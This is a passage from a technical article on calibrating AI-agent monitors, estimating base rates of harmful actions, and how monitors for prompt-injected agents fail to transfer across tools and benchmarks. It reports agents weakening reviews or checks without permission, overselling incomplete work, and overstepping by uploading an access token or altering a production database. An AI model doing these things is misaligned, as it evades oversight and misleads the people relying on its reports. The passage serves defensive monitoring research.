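The first row uses the error rates of Claude Code's monitor. Given the 95% interval for its false-positive rate (0.29% to 0.54%), the estimated base rate could be anything from 0.25% to less than zero.

Dobi and colleagues give an approximate variance, with π for the base rate:

Var(π) ≈ [Var(flag rate) + π² · Var(recall) + (1 − π)² · Var(false-positive rate)] / (recall − false-positive rate)²

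If the flag rate is measured on 100,000 actions, the false-positive rate on 10,000 benign actions and the recall on 52 harmful ones, the estimate that 0.12% of actions are harmful has a standard error of 0.08 percentage points. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate accounts for 88% of the variance. Even if the flag rate and recall were known exactly, the developer would need about 146,000 checked benign actions to reduce the standard error to 0.02 points.

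Resampling gives an interval without this formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, repeats three steps 10,000 times. Adapted to agents, they are:

1. Draw tasks at random with replacement and recompute the flag rate from their actions.
2. Draw a new recall and a new false-positive rate from binomial distributions based on the labelled data.
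3. Apply the correction.

The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 10,000 results. In the example, roughly 7% of the results would be negative. The developer can report zero as the lower limit, but a limit of zero is not evidence that the agent is harmless.

The false-positive rate has to be measured on actions that someone has checked. A common shortcut is to run the monitor on ordinary traffic and count every flag as a false positive. Some of those flags are correct, so subtracting them all removes the harm the developer wants to measure, and the estimate for that same traffic would be exactly zero.

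A monitor's error rates measured on another agent can be just as misleading. Fiedler (2026) measured Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, for language models that grade answers in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when it graded one model's answers and 0.38 when it graded another's. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. For the running example's monitor at a threshold of 80, J is 0.31, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate moves the estimated base rate by about 0.3 points.

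### When nothing is flagged

The correction also fails when the flag rate is zero. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, the automated quality gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The formula then gives zero, or a negative number if the false-positive rate is above zero. If the developer also uses the recall from that batch, 0 out of 23, and a false-positive rate of zero, the result is 0/0.

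The language model behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Zhang and colleagues found no connection in the code between the model's quality ratings and the gate's verdict. A developer whose monitor never flags anything should therefore check the raw scores before concluding that there is nothing to find.

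### Combining flags with labels

Reviewing the flagged actions avoids the subtraction. If the monitor flags 500 of 100,000 actions and reviewers confirm 100 of them, then with a recall of 83% the base rate is

100 / (0.83 × 100,000) = 0.12%

The false-positive rate no longer affects the estimate. The uncertainty in recall (70% to 92%) puts the base rate between 0.11% and 0.14%, and chance variation in the 100 confirmed cases adds about 20% either way. The recall figure could still be too high if the known harmful actions were the easy ones to notice, which would make the estimated base rate too low.

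A developer with a random labelled sample can also use the monitor's flags to make the estimate more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the harmful share in the labelled sample:

base rate = labelled harmful share + λ · (flag rate in unlabelled data − flag rate in labelled data)

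The basic version uses λ = 1, and a tuned version chooses λ to minimise the variance. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even the basic version has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. But their formulas also show that the monitor can make things worse. With a base rate of 0.1%, a recall of 83%, a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 10,000 labelled actions and unlimited unlabelled ones, the standard errors are:

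| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.078 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.064 |
| Labelled sample alone | 0.032 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.17 | 0.029 |

Two of these methods give less precise estimates than ignoring the monitor would, because the monitor raises about five flags for every harmful action, and most are false. Tuning reduces the weight on the flags but improves only slightly on plain labels.

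### Estimating the rate from unlabelled scores

Flag rates ignore how far each score is above or below the threshold. Saerens and colleagues, whose base-rate correction the previous section used, also proposed a way to estimate the new base rate from all the scores. It is an expectation–maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. Correct each action's calibrated probability from the evaluation base rate to the current estimate of the deployment base rate.
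2. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the new estimate.

The first estimate is the evaluation base rate. In the running example, with the harmful shares of the five bands as the calibration map, the estimate starts at 20% and falls to 13.8%, 10.1% and 7.8% in the first three rounds. After ten rounds it is still 2.7%. It takes more than 150 rounds to fall to 0.2%, and more than 500 to fall to 0.11%, which is 10% above the true rate of 0.1%. A program that stopped once the estimate changed by less than 0.01 percentage points per round would return about 0.5%, five times the true rate.

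*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proves that the likelihood the algorithm maximises is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. Using a standard optimiser to find it directly is therefore an easy way to avoid the algorithm's slow convergence.

The main alternative is black-box shift estimation, which was designed for classifiers with biased or uncalibrated outputs (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*). It uses the classifier's error rates on labelled data to set up one equation for each possible verdict, then solves for the share of each class in deployment. With only two classes, "harmful" and "benign", it gives the same estimate as Rogan–Gladen. It can also handle several kinds of harm, as long as the monitor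 can tell them apart. If the monitor gives each verdict at exactly the same rate for two classes, the equations have no unique solution. If the rates are merely close, small errors in the measured rates become large errors in the estimate.

Alexandari and colleagues compared the two approaches on several image datasets. In one test, the share of healthy eyes in a set of retinal photographs rose from 73% to 90%, with 1,500 images. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated class weights (lower is better), using the version of black-box estimation that averages probabilities:

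| Calibration | Expectation–maximisation | Black-box shift estimation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 0.026 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| Temperature scaling with bias terms | 0.010 | 0.014 |

Expectation–maximisation was the worse method until the calibration included bias terms, which for two classes makes it Platt scaling. Temperature scaling, which has no bias term, barely helped. Alexandari and colleagues also recommend using the average calibrated probability on the calibration set as the evaluation base rate, because otherwise the algorithm can detect a change in the base rate when there has been none. With Platt scaling fitted to 0/1 labels, that average already equals the share of harmful actions in the calibration set.

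*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains both results. It proves that expectation–maximisation converges to the true class shares if the classifier is calibrated and its outputs distinguish the classes, and it gives an example in which miscalibration alone makes the estimate wrong. Black-box estimation loses precision because it reduces the detailed scores to a few verdicts or averages.

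Expectation–maximisation may have only a small advantage over black-box estimation for rare classes, though. Alexandari and colleagues tested both methods on handwritten digits, using 8,000 images and bias-corrected calibration. When one digit made up 90% of the cases, expectation–maximisation's error was one-twelfth of black-box estimation's. When that digit made up 1%, the errors were almost equal.

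A newer method is also a poor fit for rare harm. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, report that it outperforms expectation–maximisation on two image datasets. The method assigns each case to its most probable class and counts the cases in each class. In the running example's deployment, even a score of 100 means only a 26% probability of harm, so the method would count no harmful cases even if the probabilities were correct.

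### Why rare harm defeats these methods

The running example's average scores show the difficulty. Harmful evaluation actions have an average score of 63.5 and benign ones 27.6. One version of black-box estimation uses only these averages:

base rate = (mean deployment score − mean benign score) / (mean harmful score − mean benign score)

At a base rate of 0.1%, harmful actions raise the average deployment score by 0.036 points on a 0-to-100 scale. If benign actions scored 0.4 points higher in deployment than in the evaluation, perhaps because users asked for more file deletions that month, the estimated base rate would be 1.2% instead of 0.1%.

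The evaluation data aren't precise enough either. With 1,600 benign actions, the standard error of the benign average is 0.54 points, about 15 times the effect the developer is trying to detect. Expectation–maximisation uses the scores more efficiently, but with the five-band map its standard error is still about 1.2 percentage points, 12 times the base rate. Even with a perfect map, the standard error from 100,000 unlabelled actions would be 0.15 points.

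The same problem affects the flag rate. At a threshold of 80 and a base rate of 0.1%, harmful actions add 0.034 percentage points to the flag rate and false positives add 2.8. The developer would have to know the false-positive rate to within about 1% of its value to distinguish that base rate from zero. For harm this rare, only labels from deployment give a dependable estimate, and the monitor is most useful for choosing which actions to label.

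Unlabelled data can still give an upper limit on the base rate, which cannot exceed the flag rate divided by recall, whatever the false-positive rate. If a monitor flags 0.5% of actions and has a recall of 83%, the base rate is at most about 0.6%, apart from sampling error.

### Measured rates of misbehaviour

Published figures for coding agents differ by a factor of hundreds or more. A 2026 analysis of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions found severe monitor evasion, in which the agent weakened a review or check without permission, in 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset. Severe overselling, in which the agent made its work sound more complete or better tested than it was, occurred in 1.8%.

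OpenAI's 2026 account of its internal monitoring suggests a much lower rate. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level. Including the tests, that is between 1 alert in 10,000 trajectories and 1 in 100,000.

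Several differences help explain the gap:

- **Definition.** Claiming that tests passed when nobody had run them can count as severe overselling. OpenAI's alerts concern signs of misalignment, such as working around a restriction, and its highest level is reserved for cases such as coherent scheming.
- **Unit.** A session contains many actions. If the average session had 100 actions and each severe session contained one severe action, 1.9% of sessions would be about 1 in 5,000 actions.
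- **Population.** The public sessions came from outside users with their own projects and a mix of models, and one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases. OpenAI's figures come from its own staff and agents.
- **Threshold.** The analysis counted sessions that a language model judged severe after a second model had argued against the finding. OpenAI counted alerts above a severity level of its own.

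Neither figure is corrected for the monitor's errors. If the judge in the session analysis wrongly marked 1% of clean sessions as severe and caught 90% of the severe ones, the true rate would be 1.0% when the measured rate was 1.9%. OpenAI's rate would be too low if its monitor missed many cases. The company says the monitor flagged everything employees had reported separately, but employees are most likely to notice and report the obvious cases.

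A developer can therefore use these two numbers to set the range of base rates to consider before an audit, after converting them to the right unit and definition of harm, but should not copy either one into the base-rate correction.

### From a range of base rates to a range of probabilities

Suppose the running example's developer starts with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, then audits 10,000 random actions and finds 10 harmful ones. The developer can apply the base-rate correction once for each end of the range and once for the best estimate. With the fitted Platt map, the harm probabilities are:

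| Base rate | Score 50 | Score 85 (branch deletion) | Score 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (low end before the audit) | 0.013% | 0.083% | 1.6% |
| 0.048% (low end after the audit) | 0.065% | 0.40% | 7.4% |
| 0.1% (best estimate) | 0.13% | 0.83% | 14% |
| 0.18% (high end after the audit) | 0.25% | 1.5% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 (high end before the audit) | 1.3% | 7.7% | 63% |

The audit narrows the range for the branch deletion from 0.083–7.7% to 0.40–1.5%. These ranges cover only the uncertainty in the base rate, and the uncertainty in the calibration map matters even more at a score of 99.

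If a decision rule needs a single base rate, the developer should use the mean of the plausible rates, weighted by how likely each one is. The middle of the range on a log scale is usually too low. For example, if 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 were equally likely, the mean would be 0.37%, and the branch deletion would have a 3.0% probability of harm, compared with 0.83% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The highest rate raises the mean most because it accounts for most of the harmful actions the developer should expect.

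It can be simpler to work backwards from the decision. If the developer sends every action with a harm probability above 1% to a reviewer, the base rate at which the branch deletion crosses that line is given by

base-rate odds = (0.01 / 0.99) / likelihood ratio

Under the Platt map, a score of 85 has a likelihood ratio of 8.3, so the command's probability of harm reaches the 1% review threshold at a base rate of 0.12%. That rate is inside the audit's interval of 0.048% to 0.18%, so the 10,000 labels are not enough to tell whether the command needs a review. A command that scores 99 does need one, at least under the log-odds map, because its probability of harm is above 1% throughout the interval.

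## When more than the base rate has changed

The 0.83% probability that the branch deletion is harmful depends on the assumption of prior shift, which can easily fail in deployment. If the distribution of scores for harmful or benign actions changes, the likelihood ratios change too, and the base-rate correction gives wrong probabilities even when the developer knows the exact base rate.

### Which way the probabilities err

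The normal distributions behind Platt scaling give a feel for the errors. In the earlier example, harmful actions have an average log-odds score of 1 and benign ones −1, and the log likelihood ratio is 2x. The developer keeps using that map after some scores have moved by half a unit:

| Change in deployment | Odds of harm at a score of 88 | Odds of harm at a score of 12 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
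| None | correct | correct | 0.92 |
| Benign scores rise | 4.0 times too high | 1.9 times too low | 0.86 |
| Harmful scores fall | 1.9 times too high | 4.0 times too low | 0.86 |
| Both rise | 2.7 times too high | 2.7 times too high | 0.92 |

When benign scores rise, more harmless actions receive high scores, so a high score becomes weaker evidence of harm. When harmful scores fall, the larger error is at the low end of the scale, where the calibration map underestimates the probability of harm.

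For a monitor, the usual causes are these:

| Cause | Benign scores | Harmful scores | Stated probability at high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harmless work that looks suspicious | rise | same | too high |
| More routine work than in the evaluation | fall | same | too low |
| Real harm subtler than staged harm | same | fall | too high |
| Unfamiliar tools | usually rise | often rise | usually too high |
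| New agent model | either way | either way | either way |
| New monitor version or prompt | either way | either way | either way |

### The mix of benign actions

Evaluation sets often contain many hard negatives, because easy cases don't test a monitor well. Suppose 400 of the running example's 1,600 benign actions are hard negatives, and they account for 36 of the 45 benign actions that score 80 or more. The false-positive rate is then 9% on hard negatives and 0.75% on ordinary work. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the average harm probability in the top band is 1.2% if the benign actions in deployment have the same mix, 4.3% if they are all ordinary work, and 0.37% if they are all hard negatives.

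Differences this large occur in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, 14% of harmless security questions and 20% of harmless multi-turn security conversations. It caught 91% of short attack prompts. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a flag would mean a 23% chance of an attack among ordinary coding prompts, but only 0.65% among security questions.

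In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied this problem for agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in an email, web page or other tool output. They first audited eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, depending on the evaluation. No evaluation varied its own share, and six did not test on a second benchmark or data source.

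They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. One detector was a logistic regression on the tools an agent called and on ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. Its AUROC was 0.879. With a threshold fixed on the training data, it caught 77% of attacks, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision would be only 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. That precision also depended heavily on the harmless sessions:

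| Harmless sessions | Share flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives (the test mix) | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 0.039 |

The attack rate, the threshold and the attacks are the same in every row. The detector flagged 21.8% of failed attacks, and whether those alerts are false alarms depends on the definition of harm.

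### Unfamiliar tools

To simulate new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from the detectors at test time. When every name was hidden, the logistic regression's false-positive rate at its old threshold rose from 19% to 66%. For a neural network that took the sequence of tool calls as input, the rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and the regression's from 0.879 to 0.787, so the regression now ranked sessions better than the network.

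This happened mostly because neither detector's training data included unknown tools, so training gave them no basis for scoring one. When the researchers held out a whole domain, such as email or web browsing, along with its tools, the missing tool counts raised every session's log-odds by the same amount, which ranged from 1.7 to 1.9 across domains. Hiding some tool names during training largely prevented the jump in the network's false alarms, without hurting performance on familiar tools.

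The errors also had causes other than unfamiliar inputs. A third detector processed the text of each step with a general-purpose text encoder, which handled new tool names like any other text. Its false-positive rate still rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three held-out domains, and its recall fell to 35% and 62% in the other two. The direction of the error therefore needs checking in each new setting.

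In a smaller test on agent actions, *Parallax* (2026) found that a classifier trained on the text of prompt injections wrongly blocked 14 of 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending emails, with a confidence of 1.00. No calibration map can separate these actions from harmful ones that also score 1.00. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, if a share φ of benign cases gets the maximum score, every threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least φ, which is 28% here.

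### A good ranking on a second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues also tested the detectors trained on AgentDrift on recorded runs from AgentDojo. None ranked hijacked runs above other runs better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52). The same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the runs did contain a detectable signal. The transfer failed partly because the best detectors had learned how each dataset was made. In AgentDrift, for instance, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary benign training sessions and 5% of attacked ones.

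A released monitor called AlignmentCheck did transfer. It uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set, and neither benchmark supplied training data for it. It had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo when run on Llama 3.3 70B. But its own decision rule flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of benign ones, which gives a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate.

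The exact figures are tentative because only 392 AgentDojo runs were benign, one agent model produced 81% of the hijacked runs, and Meta, which developed AlignmentCheck, had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. These weaknesses hardly affect the lesson that a monitor can keep ranking runs well in a new setting and still need a new map from scores to probabilities.

An earlier paper, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), found the same with probabilities instead of alerts. Its probes were trained on synthetic conversations to recognise situations where an AI's output could have serious consequences. They ranked conversations well on six other datasets, with a mean AUROC above 0.91, but their calibration varied between datasets, and their probabilities were mostly too low.

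The researchers balanced every test set to contain half high-stakes and half low-stakes conversations, so different base rates can't explain why the calibration curves differed. But the labels came from GPT-4o, and "high-stakes" is not the same as harmful. One of the two datasets with the worst calibration, a set of doctor–patient dialogues, had only 86 test examples, so its curve may be mostly noise. The other, on mental health, had 540, and the probes also ranked its conversations poorly.

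### Real harm that differs from staged harm

Staged attacks are convenient to collect, but much real harm involves no attacker. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that attempted changes to a production database. Each went too far in trying to finish its task. Claude Code's monitor missed 17% of real actions of this kind but only 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data. Because of this gap, a blocked action is only slightly less likely to be harmful than the synthetic test suggests, but an allowed action is about three times as likely to be harmful.

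The length of the input can matter more than the kind of harm. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of around 900,000 tokens. One design missed 88% of the long attacks but raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts, while another caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. A developer whose agents have started taking on much longer tasks should expect the old mapping from scores to probabilities to fail, but can't assume whether it will overstate or understate the risk.

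### A new agent or a new monitor

A new agent model may write different commands or explanations, which changes what a text-based monitor reads. The problem is more basic for a probe, because its weights refer to positions in one model's internal activations. Those positions mean something else in another model, which may also have a different number of them.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids this problem by describing each input by its distances to a fixed set of example inputs, which any model can process. On average, probes moved to a new model kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance in AUROC, but on one set of questions about common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73. The study measured ranking and recall, not calibration, so a transferred probe would still need a new map from scores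 to probabilities.

Changing the monitor can disrupt calibration just as much. Abbasi and colleagues ran the AlignmentCheck prompt on both Llama and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Switching from Llama to Claude cut the share of benign runs flagged on AgentDojo from 17.3% to 3.8%, but raised the share of harmless sessions flagged on AgentDrift from 22% to 31%.

When the monitor changes, the old actions and their labels are still valid, so the developer can rescore the calibration set with the new monitor and refit the map without new labels. For a new agent model, rescoring old transcripts is only a stopgap, because the new agent may not behave like the old one.

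### Testing for a shift

The easiest test compares the scores of benign actions in the evaluation with those in deployment. It needs hardly any labels when harm is rare, because nearly all deployment actions are benign. In the running example, 2.8% of deployment actions should score 80 or more. If the logs show 5%, a higher base rate could explain the difference only if about 7% of actions were harmful. An audit that found 10 harmful actions in 10,000 rules that out, so the benign scores must have risen. A deployment share of 3.3% could easily be sampling error, because the 2.8% comes from only 1,600 benign evaluation actions and has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

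The developer needs labels to detect a change in the scores of harmful actions. Tasche proves that prior shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a real change in AUROC rules out prior shift. The developer can compute the AUROC on a labelled random sample from deployment and compare it with the evaluation's 0.84. If reviewers chose actions by score, the calculation needs each action's review weight. The test is weak when harm is rare. With 10 harmful actions in the sample, the standard error is about 0.06, so a fall to 0.75 could easily be chance.

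An unchanged AUROC doesn't prove prior shift. If all scores rise by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the odds of harm estimated from them are wrong at every score.

The remaining test checks calibration separately for each type of task. The developer adds up the predicted probabilities for the labelled actions of each type and compares the total with the number found to be harmful. Suppose the map predicts 12 harmful actions among file operations and 6 among web requests, and reviewers find 5 and 13. The predicted and actual totals are both 18, so comparing only the overall totals would miss both errors. If the map were calibrated for each type, chance would produce a count of 5 or lower for file operations about 2% of the time, and a count of 13 or higher for web requests about 1% of the time.

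### Repairs without new harm labels

If only the benign scores have moved, the developer can replace the outdated half of the likelihood ratio with data from the logs. Bayes' rule gives

P(harmful | score s) = base rate × P(score s | harmful) / P(score s)

where P(score s) is the share of all deployment actions with that score. For the top band, with 5% of deployment actions in it, the result is 0.001 × 0.3375 / 0.05 = 0.68%, instead of the 1.2% from the base-rate correction. The 0.3375 still comes from the evaluation set, so the formula fails if harmful scores have moved too, as they may with new tools.

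Benign data alone can sometimes restore the ranking as well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that measures how far a run departs from a set of trusted runs. After the agent changed, comparing its runs with the old trusted runs lowered the AUROC, and replacing those with trusted runs from the changed agent restored it.

A developer who knows the new base rate can also use Tasche's method, which chooses a slope and an intercept so that the average probability equals that base rate and the probabilities imply the same AUROC as before. In Tasche's example, where the score distribution had changed along with the base rate, the ordinary correction gave an average probability of 6% when the true base rate was 5%, and implied that the AUROC had risen from 0.80 to 0.93. Matching both quantities avoids that implausible rise, but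 it assumes that the monitor ranks cases as well as it did before.

A simpler method is to move the threshold until the monitor raises alerts at its old rate. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each held-out domain. The logistic regression's false-positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%, but the neural network's recall fell to 12–27% when calculated for a 2% attack rate. Matching the alert rate controls how many sessions reviewers see, but it doesn't improve how the monitor ranks them.

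These mixed results reflect a general limit. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled data without further assumptions. For example, every action in two deployments could look the same and get the same score, even though a quarter of the actions are harmful in one deployment and three quarters in the other. The unlabelled data are identical, so any method must give the same probability in both, and that probability is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

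Their experiments give an idea of how often the assumptions fail. Eight language models judged whether answers were correct on eight kinds of task, and the researchers moved calibration maps from each task to every other, 448 transfers in all:

| Map used on the new task | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse than raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
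| The same, with a base-rate correction estimated from unlabelled scores | +0.023 | 49% |
| Platt scaling refitted on 16 new labels | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling refitted on 16 new labels | −0.171 | 9% |

The base-rate correction helped in simulations where only the base rate had changed, but on real changes of task it was the only method that made the average worse. Each transfer had just 24 test answers, so only the averages mean much. The 16 labels are also a misleading target for a monitor, because right and wrong answers were both common in these tests. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 16 actions would almost certainly contain no harmful ones.

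### Refitting the intercept

With a few harmful examples from deployment, the developer can keep the slope and refit only the intercept. This is the right correction when the odds are wrong by the same factor at every score, for example when every action's log-odds score rises by a constant.

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 deployment actions at each of three scores, chosen at random among the actions with that score. The current map, logit(p) = 1.05·x − 6.61, predicts 18 harmful actions, and they find 9:

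| Score | Labelled | Predicted harmful | Found harmful | Predicted after the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 13.3 | 6 | 6.7 |
| All | 3,000 | 18.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

The best intercept is the one that makes the predicted total equal the number found. When all the probabilities are small, the change needed is close to

ln(found / predicted) = ln(9 / 18) = −0.69

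and the exact answer is −0.70. The new map is logit(p) = 1.05·x − 7.31, and the branch deletion's probability falls from 0.83% to 0.41%. The standard error of the change is about 1/√9 = 0.33, so the 95% interval for that probability runs from roughly 0.2% to 0.8%.

As with any map fitted to deployment labels, the developer should not add an offset afterwards. The developer cannot tell from the refit whether harm was half as common as expected or high-scoring benign work was twice as common, but the harm probability is the same either way.

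### Slope, task types and starting again

Nine harmful actions are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Its standard error would be about 0.46, so any slope from about 0.1 to 2 would be compatible with the data. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take nearly 200 harmful actions at the same three scores. The slope is worth refitting when AUROC has clearly changed, or when the predictions are too high at one end of the scale and too low at the other.

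Medical researchers face the same choice when they take a risk model to a new hospital. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes how to use likelihood-ratio tests to decide how much of a model to update. For a calibration map, the developer can start by comparing the old map with one whose slope and intercept have both been refitted. If twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 5.99, the test rejects the old map at the 5% level. The developer then compares the intercept-only refit with the full refit, and changes the slope only if twice the gain exceeds 3.84.

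Updating more of a model's parameters does not always give better results. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, re-estimating the whole model never performed better than adjusting the intercept alone or both the intercept and slope, and it often needed far more data to perform as well.

If types of task differ, each can have its own intercept, but separate fits to a handful of cases would be erratic. Shrinkage pulls each type's correction towards the common map. While probabilities are small, a simple version multiplies the odds of harm for a task type by

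(found + k) / (predicted + k)

where a larger k pulls harder. With k = 4, the web requests, where reviewers found 13 harmful actions and the map predicted 6, get a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.2. The file operations get 0.56 instead of 0.42. A type with 2 predicted and none found gets 0.67, whereas a separate fit would declare everything in it safe. The right k depends on how much task types really differ, which the developer can estimate by testing several values on held-out tasks.

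Starting again takes the most labels, but it makes sense when the monitor no longer ranks actions usefully or when different kinds of work need differently shaped maps. Even then, old examples may help. McKenzie and colleagues found that training a probe on their synthetic data and then on as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting worked much better than training it on the new examples alone.

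### Harms that no label covers

None of these repairs can supply a likelihood ratio for a kind of harm that appears in no labelled set. If the monitor gives such actions low scores, the map will assign them a low probability of harm, and calibration checks that contain none of them won't reveal the error. The developer also can't estimate the error from the labelled kinds of harm, because the monitor may score the unlabelled kinds quite differently.

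Random audits eventually find the more common kinds of harm missing from the labels. If one kind makes up a tenth of all harm in the running example, it occurs once in 10,000 actions, and an audit of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. For a kind that makes up a hundredth, the chance is 90%. If reviewers fail to recognise a harm and label it benign, a larger audit only makes the mistake look better supported. Wherever the probabilities are used, the developer should therefore state which kinds of harm the labels contain, and treat a low probability as evidence about those kinds alone.

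## Using the probabilities and checking them in deployment

A harm probability of 0.83% for the branch deletion becomes useful once the developer puts a price on each kind of mistake. Let c be the cost of intervening on a benign action and L the loss from letting a harmful one through. Allowing an action with harm probability p costs p·L on average, and intervening costs (1 − p)·c. Intervening is cheaper when

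p > c / (c + L)

Suppose a harmful action costs $100,000 on average. A $10 review is then worth paying for if the probability of harm is above about 0.01%. If blocking a benign action wastes $1,000 of work, blocking is better than allowing when the probability of harm is above about 1%.

Elkan derives the threshold for the general case, in which correct decisions can have costs too. The threshold depends only on the relative sizes of the costs, so doubling every cost leaves it unchanged. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines, a mistake in the cost table of a well-known dataset on German loans. The equivalent mistake for a monitor is to count the lost work twice, as a cost of blocking and as a benefit of allowing.

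### Allow, review or block

The two thresholds compare each intervention with doing nothing. They don't help with the choice between reviewing and blocking. If reviewers never made mistakes, a $10 review would prevent the same harm as a $1,000 block, and blocking would make sense only above 99%. Suppose instead that reviewers catch 60% of harmful actions. A review then costs $10 plus 40% of the expected loss:

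| Score | Harm probability | Allow | Review | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013% | $13 | $15 | $1,000 | Allow |
| 50 | 0.13% | $130 | $60 | $1,000 | Review |
| 85 (branch deletion) | 0.83% | $830 | $340 | $990 | Review |
| 90 | 1.3% | $1,300 | $540 | $990 | Review |
| 99 | 14% | $14,000 | $5,800 | $860 | Block |

Blocking becomes cheaper than reviewing at a probability of 2.4%, which corresponds to a score of about 94. The decision to block at a score of 99 depends on which map is used, because the map fitted on raw scores gives a probability of only 1.9% there, which makes reviewing cheaper.

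At these prices the developer should review everything that scores above about 12, which is more than half of all actions, but few teams could review that many. When reviewers are scarce, the threshold depends on how many actions they can review, and the probabilities may not matter.

### When the ranking is enough

Reviewing the most suspicious 1% of actions needs only the order of the scores, so calibration and the base-rate correction change nothing.

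That stops being true when losses differ between actions. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, so it can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. Suppose an action that scores 50 could cost $400,000, while the branch deletion could cost $100,000. Their expected losses are $540 and $830, so the developer should review the branch deletion first. Reading the scores as percentages would have given $200,000 and $85,000, which reverses the order.

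Calibration also matters when several monitors send actions to the same reviewers, because an 85 from one monitor and a logit of 2 from another can't be compared until both are converted to probabilities. If the probabilities are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of harmful actions. Even low probabilities can contribute substantially to this sum. For example, 50,000 actions at 0.013% each add about 6.5 to the expected total.

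*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier can support the best decision at one threshold while being badly calibrated everywhere else, as long as it puts cases on the correct side of that threshold. If the base rate is uncertain, the classifier has to be calibrated over a range of thresholds. In the running example, the audit put the base rate between 0.048% and 0.18%. The score at which blocking beats reviewing is 97 at the lower rate and 90 at the higher one, so for the blocking decision the calibration map has to be accurate between 90 and 97, and an error at 40 does not matter.

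### Combining the steps of a task

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a calibrated 1% probability of harm. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one harmful step would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. If the harm always came in whole tasks, with every step harmful or none, it would be 1%. Without knowing how the steps depend on each other, the developer can only say that

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one harmful step) ≤ sum of the pᵢ

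which here means between 1% and 10%. The expected number of harmful steps is 0.1 in either case, because expectations add up whether or not events are independent.

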